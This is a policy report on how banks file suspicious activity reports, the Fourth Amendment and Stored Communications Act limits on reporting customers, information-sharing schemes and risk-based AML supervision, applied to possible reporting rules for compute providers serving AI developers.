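A bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects facts that may justify one. It can take another 30 days if it has not identified a suspect, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). The report includes a written account of what happened. In *Money laundering and AML compliance*, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance, compares the typical report to an office memo of two to four pages.

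Federal law prevents a customer from suing a bank or its staff for reporting suspicious activity. Most courts have applied this protection without asking whether the bank acted in good faith, so a bank takes little legal risk by filing a needless report.

The report goes into FinCEN's database, where a local team of investigators may find it. These teams meet regularly in 94 federal court districts to look for new leads and assign them to agencies, according to the IRS, whose criminal investigators lead or join the teams. If the local team overlooks the bakery, an agent investigating the trading company three years later may still find the report by searching for the company's name.

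### What the bank may tell the customer

The bank must not tell the bakery that it filed a report, or reveal anything that would show a report exists. A warning could let a suspect move the money or threaten the employee who wrote the report. But bank staff were often unsure what else they could say, especially to customers who might be victims of fraud.

FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued on September 2 with four federal banking regulators, confirmed that the secrecy duty does not cover the underlying facts. A bank can ask the bakery where the $140,000 came from and what it was for. It can also say that it is delaying a payment or closing the account because it suspects fraud. The bank does not break the rule by discussing the transactions, even if the customer guesses that it has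 filed a report.

The statement does not change the law, but it should make banks more willing to ask questions before they report. One conversation can resolve an alert that would otherwise add another report to the database.

### How many reports banks file

American financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up about 12 percent from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The ten largest filers submitted about 45 percent of the reports in fiscal year 2024, an average of more than 200,000 each, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

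Britain's National Crime Agency received about 870,000 reports in the year to March 2024, a similar number per head. Other European countries have historically filed far fewer. In 2014 the European Union, which then included Britain, produced almost a million reports, and Britain and the Netherlands received over 65 percent of them. The 2014 figures come from a 2017 study by Europol, the EU's police agency, summarized in Taxlive's *Europol report on anti money laundering framework trends developments and recommendations*.

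### Why banks report too much

Bankers and regulators use the term "defensive filing" for reports that a bank files mainly to protect itself. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Előd Takáts (2006) worked out when even an honest bank that wanted only to keep its costs down would file such reports.

In his model, a bank handles a transaction that may or may not be money laundering. The bank can spend money to monitor the transaction, which gives it a strong or a weak warning sign. It then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, decides how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if the investigation proves laundering that the bank did not report.

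The result assumes that the bank can never be certain a transaction is innocent, that it cannot convey in a short report exactly how suspicious the transaction is, and that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew at the time. Most importantly, it assumes that the bank pays a fine for laundering it failed to report, while reporting an innocent customer costs it only the paperwork.

A bank that sees only a weak warning sign compares the cost of filing with the fine it risks by staying silent. It files anyway if:

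fine > cost of a report ÷ (chance of laundering despite the weak sign × chance that the government finds out)

To see how this works, suppose that 1 percent of transactions are laundering and that the warning sign is right 90 percent of the time. A transaction with a weak sign then has about a 0.11 percent chance of being laundering. Suppose also that monitoring a transaction costs $10, a report costs $100, and the government discovers 10 percent of unreported laundering. These numbers are invented, but the model then gives the following results:

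| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Share of transactions it reports | Chance that a reported transaction is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $23,000 | Doesn't monitor, because paying fines is cheaper | None | No reports |
| About $23,000 to $890,000 | Monitors and reports strong signs | 11 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Above about $890,000 | Monitors and reports everything | 100 percent | 1 percent |

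At the highest fines, the government receives the most reports but learns nothing from them, because a reported transaction is no more likely to be laundering than any other. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". He also concludes, surprisingly, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will put more effort into investigating more serious crimes, which already makes it riskier for the bank not to report. In the example, if the government discovered 20 percent of unreported laundering, the bank would begin reporting everything at a fine of about $446,000.

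American data from the time fitted the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks. Takáts also counted only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offense, so a SAR that helped convict someone of drug trafficking might not appear in his figures.

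Better data from Italy, however, show that pressure on banks can produce useful reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections with those of other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took some action afterward, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This finding and Takáts's may both be right, because an inspector can examine how a bank reaches its decisions, while the fine in Takáts's model depends only on whether the bank missed a case.

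### Making needless reports less attractive

Takáts suggested lowering the fines, or promising not to fine banks for a certain period if they have a good reporting record. He also proposed a fee for each report. In the example above, tripling the cost of a report would triple the fine at which the bank starts to report everything. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, and each bank would still have a reason to hold back weak reports. The United States has not introduced such a fee, and charging someone for reporting a crime would be awkward.

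FinCEN has tried to reduce the work involved in deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report. In October 2025 guidance, it told banks that they do not have to document why they decided against filing. Before that, a cautious bank could find it easier to file a report than to justify not filing one. FinCEN also said that a cash transaction near $10,000 is not by itself a reason to file.

Another change concerned customers a bank had already reported. In 2000 FinCEN had suggested that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and over time this came to be treated as a duty to review the customer again after every SAR. FinCEN said that banks have no such duty and can rely on their ordinary monitoring. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent describing the problems as "pain points" for financial institutions.

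It is too early to judge the effect, because fiscal year 2025 ended nine days before the guidance appeared. In Takáts's model, the guidance makes it slightly easier for a bank not to file, which should discourage some weak reports. But the legal duties and penalties are unchanged, so a bank that fears a large fine still has a good reason to file.

### How investigators use the reports

The least favorable figures come from banks. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, 19 banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of the reports. If that figure held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry from an investigator.

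The banks could count only the inquiries they received, so they would have missed any case in which an investigator used a SAR without contacting the bank that filed it. But the Europol study found a similarly low rate from the government's side, with only about 10 percent of reports in the EU leading to further investigation, a share that had barely changed since 2006.

Investigators are much more positive. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57 percent replied. An estimated 72 percent of those who conducted investigations had used BSA reports, which include currency transaction reports as well as SARs. At least 74 percent of users said they had no other source for the information or only a less efficient one. The reports also helped many of them narrow or drop an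 investigation.

These findings are compatible with the banks' figures, because a small share of a very large number of reports can still help many cases. According to FBI data for fiscal year 2025, subjects of investigations in five major FBI programs appeared in about 20,000 SARs, roughly 0.4 percent of a year's filings. Yet 39 percent of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime had a link to a SAR or a currency transaction report.

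The reports mostly add to cases that began in some other way. In 89 percent of the investigations that IRS criminal investigators opened in 2025, the main subject already appeared in at least one BSA report, but only about one in ten investigations started from a SAR. McKenzie likewise writes that police mainly search the database for people they already suspect, and that nobody reads most SARs.

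FinCEN's numbers are less bleak, though they measure something slightly different. By late 2019, law enforcement had opened or downloaded at least 60 percent of all SARs. The FBI says its software searches every report and that agents get monthly emails about new reports relevant to their open cases. Agencies ran 63.9 million searches in 2025, but many were probably automatic, since over 61 million came through the systems of agencies with integrated access to the data.

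Nobody knows how many reports made a difference to a case. In 2022 GAO found that most agencies did not collect this information, so FinCEN could not tell banks which of their reports had been useful, as the ABA Banking Journal noted at the time. FinCEN surveys its database users instead, and 91 percent of those who answered in 2025 called the data valuable. But FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful. In its surveys from 2018 to 2022, between 2 and 10 percent of those asked replied.

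Defenders of the system reasonably respond to complaints about unused reports by pointing out that a report may become useful later. A bank that reports a bakery cannot know whether a trading company linked to the bakery will turn up in a fraud case in three years. If it does, the report may give the investigator an account number or a partner's name that they would not have found otherwise.

This answer also weakens Takáts's argument, because reports in his model serve only as alarms. A million reports about other people do little to hinder an investigator who searches for a name. But weak reports do hinder the teams that read new SARs for leads, because each takes time away from a better report. A large archive also holds the names of many people who did nothing wrong.

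A government that oversees computing power could build an archive with less effort by requiring providers to file routine reports on every customer above a threshold, much as banks file currency transaction reports. Officials could later search for any of these customers, whether or not a provider had found them suspicious. Suspicion reports would then need to serve only as alarms, so they could be much narrower than SARs.

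### Looking for five customers among 10,000

Even good checks produce mostly false alerts when the problem they screen for is rare, as with software that picks out training runs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that compute providers have 10,000 large customers between them, that five of these are of concern, and that the providers' checks flag 90 percent of the customers of concern and 2 percent of the others.

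On average, the checks flag 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 customers of concern and 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200 innocent ones. About 2 percent of the roughly 204 flagged customers are of concern.

The next table compares this case with three variations. In the first, providers lower their standard for reporting because they fear penalties. In the second, they flag only customers with stronger warning signs. In the third, they apply the original checks only to the 500 customers whose ownership or funding remains unexplained, a group assumed to include four of the five customers of concern.

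| Approach | Customers of concern found | Innocent customers flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checks: 90 percent detection, 2 percent false alarms | 4.5 | 200 | 2.2 percent |
| Defensive reporting: 95 percent detection, 10 percent false alarms | 4.75 | 1,000 | 0.5 percent |
| Stronger signs required: 70 percent detection, 0.2 percent false alarms | 3.5 | 20 | 15 percent |
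| Original checks on 500 unexplained customers only | 3.6 | 10 | 27 percent |

Defensive reporting reports about 800 more innocent customers and finds, on average, 0.25 more customers of concern. Narrowing the group being checked to 500 customers removes about 95 percent of the false alerts, but it also reduces detection because it leaves out one customer of concern, whom better checks can't find.

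The narrowest approach may not be best. A regulator with a handful of staff could read 204 reports a year, though not 4.8 million SARs, and missing one dangerous customer might be worse than troubling 190 innocent ones. The best approach depends on what happens after an alert. The original checks seem acceptable if an alert leads to a few questions. But if it leads a provider to suspend service, the checks would stop about 44 innocent developers for each one of concern, some of them in the middle of expensive training runs.

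Providers should therefore ask the customer for an explanation before reporting, as banks can, unless asking would help the customer destroy evidence. Because there would be so few reports, the regulator could also tell the provider whether each one was useful. Representatives of financial firms wanted broader and faster feedback of this kind in all seven group interviews that GAO held with them for its 2024 audit.

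### Defining "suspicious" for lawful work

The United States deliberately left "suspicious" vague for banks. Takáts explains that a precise definition would show launderers how to avoid being reported, while a vague one makes banks keep learning how laundering works. FinCEN publishes warning signs for particular schemes, but representatives in six of GAO's seven interviews wanted more detailed guidance that they could turn into rules for their software.

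A vague duty to report suspicious activity would be much harder for a compute provider to follow than for a bank, because the provider handles mostly lawful work and has few past cases to learn from. It also cannot rely much on what is normal for a customer. A young company's first large training run is unusual for that company, and so is any attempt to build a bigger model than before. A provider that faced a large fine under a vague duty would probably report every ambitious customer.

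A compute rule should instead list events that a provider can observe and that suggest deception:

| Reportable event | Innocent explanation to rule out first |
|---|---|
| Identity or ownership documents turn out to be false | A clerical error or a recent reorganization |
| A customer declares inference, but its chips and network traffic show a large training run | The customer changed its plans and forgot to say so |
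| Accounts presented as unrelated have the same owner and together exceed the threshold | Subsidiaries that buy separately |
| A customer makes its work slower in ways that hide what kind of work it is | A software fault or an authorized security test |

The list of reportable events would need regular revision, and the reporting form should have a separate box for each event. American suspicious activity report (SAR) forms had no separate categories for human trafficking and human smuggling until 2018, which made it harder for investigators to find reports about either.

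Publishing the list of reportable events would tell customers what to avoid, which vagueness is meant to prevent. But to avoid every event on it, a customer has to identify itself truthfully and describe its work accurately, and the government wants both. A developer that declares a large training run and is building something dangerous would not trigger a report, so the government would have to question such developers itself.

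## Passing customer records to the government and to other firms

American law requires banks to report certain customers to the government, but it generally forbids cloud companies to give the government customer records unless an agency demands them through legal process. A compute provider that noticed a customer using false documents could therefore break the law by telling the Commerce Department. Congress could change the law, but any new reporting duty would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, including searches of people's papers.

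### Why banks can report customers without a warrant

Police generally need a warrant to look for bank statements in a suspect's home, but the Constitution lets them get the same information from the bank without one. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government only when it carries out a search or seizure.
2. A demand for records is a search of the customer only if it invades a reasonable expectation of privacy.
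3. People cannot reasonably expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business.
4. Bank customers voluntarily give their banks the information in their records.

The customer therefore has no constitutional objection when the bank hands over the records. Lawyers call the claim about voluntarily shared information the third-party doctrine.

The reasonable-expectations test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had bugged a public phone booth. The Supreme Court applied it to banks in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Treasury agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia had subpoenaed Mitch Miller's checks and deposit slips from two banks, which complied without telling him. Seven of the nine justices held that Miller had no protected interest in the records. They reasoned that bank employees saw the records in the ordinary course of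 business, and that by revealing his affairs to the bank, Miller took the risk that it would pass the information on. In 1979 the Court extended this reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a home telephone.

The bank can also object on its own behalf. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), bankers, depositors and civil libertarians challenged the Bank Secrecy Act, and the Court upheld it by six votes to three. The Court held that making a bank keep records was not a search, because the government could see the records only through ordinary legal process. It found reports on large cash transactions reasonable because they contained limited information and Congress had found that criminals used such transactions. The Court did not decide whether customers could object to reports on domestic cash transactions, since none of the depositors had shown that a report would cover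 them. Two justices in the majority warned that more intrusive reporting might be unconstitutional.

Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978 because it thought *Miller* left bank customers with too little protection. Federal agencies that want a customer's bank records must usually notify the customer, who can challenge the demand in court. But the Act exempts the reports that banks file under the BSA, and it protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people. A compute law copied from it would exclude nearly every customer large enough to train a leading model.

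### Phone locations and the limits of the doctrine

The Supreme Court first refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a large class of business records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained a robbery suspect's past locations from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search. It distinguished phone location records from bank records because location records reveal far more about a person's life, and because the person doesn't really choose to share them, since a phone produces them whenever it is on.

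The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to search its users' location histories for phones near the bank. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 devices and eventually named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the location service on. Six justices found that there had been a search but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

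Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, said that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." She also compared location histories to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Both statements could matter a good deal for cloud customers. But the opinion repeated *Carpenter*'s contrast between phone locations and bank records, and did not overrule *Miller*.

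Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would abandon the third-party doctrine and ask instead whether the records are the customer's property. He doubted that most Americans expect no privacy in what their banks, doctors or technology companies hold, and asked whether the Court was giving the doctrine "a quiet burial". Justice Alito, dissenting, thought *Miller* should have decided the case because Google, like a bank, used the information for its own business. Choosing to use a location service seems no less voluntary than opening a bank account, which most adults need. For now, lower courts must follow *Miller* wherever the Supreme Court has not made an exception.

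Before *Chatrie*, courts often did so for digital records too. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, called customer data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase "directly analogous" to bank records, according to a legal brief quoted by The Sentinel (2026). The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in June 2025. Fallon, a litigation lawyer, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court found in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Because such searches can be very revealing, the Pennsylvania ruling looks harder to defend after *Chatrie* than the Coinbase ruling.

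### Businesses that objected to reporting

Recent challenges to AML reporting have mostly come from businesses that had to file the reports, and *Shultz* still gives the government a strong answer to them. In December 2025, the Eleventh Circuit relied on *Shultz* to uphold the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their owners, as a "uniform and limited reporting requirement" (Hardy, Granwell and Danch 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*). The law applied to every company that met its definition, left officials no discretion over whom to cover and restricted who could see the data. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear two challenges to the same law (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*).

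FinCEN did worse with its border orders, which make money services businesses report small cash transactions. On July 13, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld an injunction that protects businesses in and around San Diego from the March 2025 order. McDermott's law-firm alert *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) explains the court's reasons. Congress let FinCEN impose such requirements quickly by "order", but this one was a rule because it covered every money services business in an area with more than a million residents and rested on general findings about cartels. FinCEN should therefore have asked for public comment first. Its published notice also omitted the cost of compliance.

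Businesses could easily show the burden of the order. Esperanza Gomez Escobar, who owns a small money-transfer shop in San Diego, estimated that the reports would take at least 14.8 extra hours of work a day. In the one week the order applied to her, she lost more than half of the customers she explained it to, and a competitor five minutes away was exempt. Another business expected to spend about 1,595 hours a month on roughly 4,000 reports, or about 24 minutes on each, according to an April 2026 complaint summarized by Orrick (2026).

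The Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether the order also violated the Fourth Amendment. The civil liberties site Papers, Please! (2026) complains that the court considered only the rights of the businesses and ignored the customers they had to report. In *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas relied partly on the Fourth Amendment when it blocked enforcement against the businesses that sued. The government appealed, and the Fifth Circuit heard the case in November 2025 but had not ruled by September 3, 2026, according to *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represents the businesses.

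Two older cases outside banking are closer to what a compute provider might face. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker first. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data on all their local hosts every month. The judge found that the companies had their own privacy interest in these records, which they kept from competitors.

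A routine report on customers above a published computing threshold resembles the cash reports in *Shultz* more than the data New York wanted, because it would cover few customers and contain only a few facts about each. An unlimited right to inspect a provider's customer files would be much riskier for the government. Commerce should also create the reporting duty through ordinary rulemaking and estimate its cost. Congress has exempted export-control rules from most of the procedural requirements that FinCEN violated. That exemption protects the November 2026 remote-access rule, but a domestic reporting duty would probably need a different legal basis.

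### Which cloud records the Constitution protects

A cloud customer's name, address and payment details are much like what Miller gave his banks, and courts would probably treat them the same way. Chip-hours are a slightly harder case because the provider's meters produce them automatically, much as phone companies' equipment produced the records in *Carpenter*. But chip-hours still belong with bank records on both of *Carpenter*'s grounds, since a bill for 800 chips shows little about anybody's private life and a company that negotiates such an order knows that the provider will meter it.

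Courts would be more likely to protect the code, training data and finished model. Justice Kagan's comments about emails and documents don't bind lower courts, because they weren't needed to decide a case about location. But they fit a developer's files well. The provider stores or processes these files for the customer and usually has no business reason to look at them.

Power readings and network traffic fall between billing records and the contents of a customer's files. If they show only that a cluster is busy, they reveal little more than the bill does. If software can use them to work out what kind of model a customer is building, the customer can argue that the government is indirectly learning what is in the customer's files. No court appears to have ruled on this. A cautious rule would have providers report a conclusion, such as "probably training", without sending the underlying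 data.

Many of the customers that worry the Commerce Department could not raise these arguments, because the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. But a Chinese company's American subsidiary does have such rights, and so do the American developers that a general safety rule would cover.

### The statute that stops cloud companies from reporting

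Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because *Miller* had left it unclear whether the Constitution protected messages held by a company. The Act covers firms that offer electronic communications, storage or computer processing to the public over a network, which includes most cloud companies. It probably does not cover an operator that leases a whole data center to one tenant under a private contract.

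A covered provider may not disclose the contents of customers' files to anyone, or other customer records to an American government agency, unless an exception applies. It may disclose them if the customer consents, if someone is in danger of death or serious injury, or if it needs to protect its own rights or property. It can therefore report a customer who attacks its network, but generally can't volunteer that a customer seems to be training a large model for a blacklisted company.

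An agency can still obtain the records by demanding them, and it needs stronger legal process for more sensitive material:

| Record | Probable constitutional position | What the agency usually needs under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, means of payment | Unprotected, like bank records | Subpoena |
| Chip-hours | Probably unprotected | Subpoena for length and type of service, court order for detailed use |
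| Power readings and network traffic | Unsettled | Court order |
| Code, training data, model | Probably protected | Warrant |

To get a court order, the agency must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. The Act therefore works well when investigators already suspect somebody, but badly for a system like the BSA, in which the government depends on firms to point out customers nobody had suspected.

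The Act's restriction on sharing customer records covers only American federal, state and local agencies, so a provider may give a customer's billing records to a competitor or a foreign government without violating it. The Act also has no general exception for reports that a regulation requires. If Commerce had finalized its 2024 proposal, providers could have argued that the rule required disclosures that Congress had forbidden.

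A provider could get around the Act by making consent a condition of its contracts with large customers. This would be enough for a voluntary scheme, since a company that needs hundreds of chips is unlikely to refuse if every provider asks. But providers that wanted to attract secretive customers could leave the clause out, so a government that relied on consent would have to require the clause.

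Congress already requires cloud companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit, and the Stored Communications Act has an exception for these reports. The companies must report what they find but do not have to search for it. This distinction matters constitutionally because a private firm that searches at the government's direction can count as the government's agent, a rule that Justice Gorsuch repeated in *Chatrie*. A compute law could likewise require reports based on identity documents and meters without making providers examine customers' code.

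### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, announced a bill in June 2026 that would remove part of the obstacle. Under the bill, cloud providers could voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9546, was introduced in the House on June 30 (U.S. Congress, *Cloud Security Act*, 2026). An amendment to the annual defense bill would add the same exception. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have become law.

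The sponsors describe the bill somewhat differently. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar says the bill will "require" companies to protect their products by verifying who their users are. But the same announcement describes the bill as giving providers tools to flag misuse, which better fits Gottheimer's account of voluntary reports. A law that only permits providers to report misuse would not require them to find out who their customers are.

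Voluntary reporting would still be an improvement for providers that want to cooperate. But a provider that reports a large customer may lose it to a competitor that doesn't report, and dishonest customers will look for the provider least willing to report. The bill would also not cover American developers, or foreign ones without links to an adversary. A general oversight scheme would need to make reporting compulsory and protect providers from lawsuits by the customers they report, as banks are protected.

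### How banks share information

A single bank often sees only part of a laundering scheme. Sections 314(a) and 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act let American firms share information that helps reveal the rest. Under section 314(a), an investigator with reasonable suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing gives FinCEN a list of names. FinCEN sends it to more than 14,000 financial institutions, normally every two weeks. Each institution searches its recent accounts and transactions and has two weeks to report any match. It reports only that a match exists, so the investigator needs a subpoena or other legal process to get the documents.

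FinCEN has reported that about 95 percent of the requests on which it received feedback contributed to arrests or indictments. That rate is high, but investigators may be more likely to send feedback about successful cases, and they reserve the procedure for important ones. The procedure also protects customers fairly well, since a bank that finds no match sends nothing.

Section 314(b) lets banks share information with each other. If a bank sees suspicious money arriving from an account at another bank, it can ask that bank who owns the account and why the payment was made. Both banks must register with FinCEN and keep the answers confidential, and the law then protects them from liability for sharing. They may discuss the underlying facts but cannot use section 314(b) to exchange SARs. No bank has to answer, so how well the system works depends on how much effort its members put in.

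Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, founded in 2015, brings police and large banks together to work on live cases. The National Crime Agency credits it with supporting more than 950 investigations and contributing to over 280 arrests and the seizure or freezing of more than £86 million. The banks also identified over 7,400 suspect accounts. These results are useful in particular cases, but the sum seized or frozen is tiny compared with the more than £100 billion that the agency thinks criminals may launder through Britain each year. Privacy campaigners object that police can give banks the names of people they have not charged, and that the banks may then close those people's accounts.

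Singapore tried to limit that danger when it launched COSMIC, a platform run by its central bank, in April 2024. Six large banks can use it to share details of corporate customers that show several warning signs of shell-company abuse, misuse of trade finance or the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank must make its own assessment and give the customer a chance to explain before ending the relationship. There is still little public evidence of what COSMIC has achieved, but the platform is probably the best model for compute providers because it deals with companies, requires grounds for suspicion and covers evasion of weapons controls.

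Five Dutch banks founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland in 2020 to search their combined payments for signs of money laundering that no single bank could see. They replaced customers' names with codes and started with business accounts. When the government proposed a law to extend joint monitoring, the Dutch data protection authority warned in 2022 of mass surveillance by banks, because the system would have examined the payments of millions of people who were not suspected of anything. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation then allowed banks to share data mainly about higher-risk customers, and in 2024 the banks decided to end the project in its existing form.

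### Sharing between compute providers

Compute providers have a simpler reason than banks to share information. A customer could use 4 × 10^25 FLOP at each of three providers and stay below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at all of them. Somebody has to add up the three amounts to find that the total, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the threshold.

The Stored Communications Act would let compute providers exchange billing records directly, but doing so would be risky under antitrust law. A few companies dominate the cloud market, and each would like to know what its competitors' largest customers buy. They could use the information to divide up customers or raise prices, and an agreement to refuse a particular customer could amount to an illegal boycott. In 2015, Congress created an antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats, but specified that it did not permit them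 to exchange customer lists. Compute providers would need an exemption that covers customer identities and amounts of computing but excludes prices and future plans.

A neutral clearinghouse would need less sharing, because providers would never see each other's figures. Each provider would send it the customer's identifier and total FLOP, and the clearinghouse would tell the regulator when a combined total crossed the threshold. Replacing company names with codes would add little protection by itself, because anyone who knew the method could apply it to a public list of a few million companies and compare the results. The law would have to restrict access to the records and set a date for deleting them.

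Making the clearinghouse a private body would not avoid the constitutional questions. In 2016 a federal appeals court treated the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, legally a private nonprofit, as part of the government or its agent. Congress would do better to authorize the clearinghouse openly, with an exception to the Stored Communications Act and protection from lawsuits for providers that follow the rules.

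The clearinghouse could also leave out most customers. If providers had to report only customers that used at least a tenth of the threshold, it would never receive the names of the thousands of smaller companies that rent a few chips at a time. A developer would need more than ten providers to cross the threshold without appearing in the records, and dividing a large training run among that many unconnected clusters would be slow and expensive.

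## Matching effort to risk and counting the cost

Every check on a customer takes staff time. A regulator can require the same checks for every customer, or it can let each firm do more where it sees more risk. AML rules call the second option the risk-based approach. The choice affects both how much banks spend and what they find.

### One customer, two programs

A company that exports used cars to West Africa opens a bank account. Its trade is legal, but launderers have used such exports to move money, because a car's price is easy to misstate and someone unconnected to the sale may pay for it.

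A bank with a fixed checklist collects a car exporter's registration papers and its owners' passports, just as it would for a dentist. It files the form without asking who buys the cars, and looks again in a year. A bank with a risk-based program puts the exporter in a high-risk group. It asks for shipping documents and the names of the main buyers, reviews the account every month and asks for an explanation whenever somebody other than the buyer pays. It makes time for this by doing fewer checks on low-risk customers such as the dentist.

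Matching effort to risk can shift a lot of staff time to the riskiest customers. If a bank has 2,000 staff hours a year for 1,000 business customers, applying the same checklist to all of them gives each two hours. If it instead spends one hour on each of 950 ordinary customers, it has 1,050 hours left for the 50 riskiest, or 21 hours each. Those 50 get more than ten times as much attention without any added staff time, but a launderer whom the bank mistakes for an ordinary customer gets half as much as before.

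FATF made the risk-based approach the first of its 40 recommendations in February 2012. Its earlier standards had allowed the approach in some areas, but firms still spent much of their effort on harmless customers. Since 2012 FATF has expected countries to assess their own risks, make firms do more where risks are high and let them do less where risks are low. It also hoped that simpler checks would help poor people who have few documents to open accounts.

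### Why banks still document everything

A bank can prove that it finished a checklist, but if it uses its judgment, it has to defend that judgment later, sometimes to an examiner who already knows how the case turned out. If the exporter turns out to be a launderer, 21 hours will look like too few. The bank therefore writes down its reasons for every risk rating, which adds paperwork to an approach that was supposed to reduce it. The Bank Policy Institute complains that examiners keep pushing banks to investigate irrelevant matters, which takes time away from better ways of detecting crime.

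Official data partly support the banks. GAO found that federal supervisors cited about 23 percent of their banks for BSA violations each year in fiscal years 2015 to 2018. The most common violations concerned currency transaction reports (CTRs), suspicious activity reports (SARs) and the name searches that banks run for investigators. The supervisors described these violations as largely technical, such as an occasional late report. They cited faults in the compliance program in only about 1.4 percent of examinations.

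The same data suggest that banks worry more than they need to, since the three agencies that took formal enforcement action over the BSA did so in less than 1 percent of their examinations. But a bank cannot know in advance whether it will face such action, and extra documents cost less than a public penalty.

### The 2026 proposals

On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed to rewrite the requirements for AML programs. Three federal bank supervisors issued matching proposals for the banks they oversee. The Federal Reserve followed on July 7 with similar proposed changes for its own banks, according to Morrison Foerster.

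The proposals separate designing a program from carrying it out. According to Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT*, a legal summary, the design would have to include risk-based policies and controls, independent testing, staff training and a compliance officer based in the United States. A bank would also have to take account of the government's published AML priorities and direct its resources to higher-risk customers and activities. It would then have to carry out the program "in all material respects".

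The main change for banks concerns enforcement. A bank with a properly designed program would generally face serious action only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out, not for "isolated, technical, or immaterial" faults. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), other supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of a planned enforcement action so that FinCEN could review it first.

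FinCEN (2026) said that the change would reduce the burden on firms and make supervisors judge programs' effectiveness more consistently. FinCEN also accepts that no bank can catch every illicit transaction. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) calls this view of effectiveness deliberately pragmatic. If supervisors applied it, a bank could review the dentist less often without fearing a penalty for missing one illicit payment.

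Skeptics doubt that FinCEN's proposed rule would change much. FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the bureau would bring civil cases over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious" failures, as Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) recalls, but banks kept documenting everything. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) finds that the programs' essential structure would stay the same. Some banks could even end up worse off. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* warns that once FinCEN hears about every planned case, it may join many more of them and add its own penalties.

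Others worry the change would go too far. Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, describes a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. A run of late reports may be trivial, or it may be the first sign that a bank has too few staff to read its alerts, and a supervisor who has to wait for a systemic failure may act only after the money has gone.

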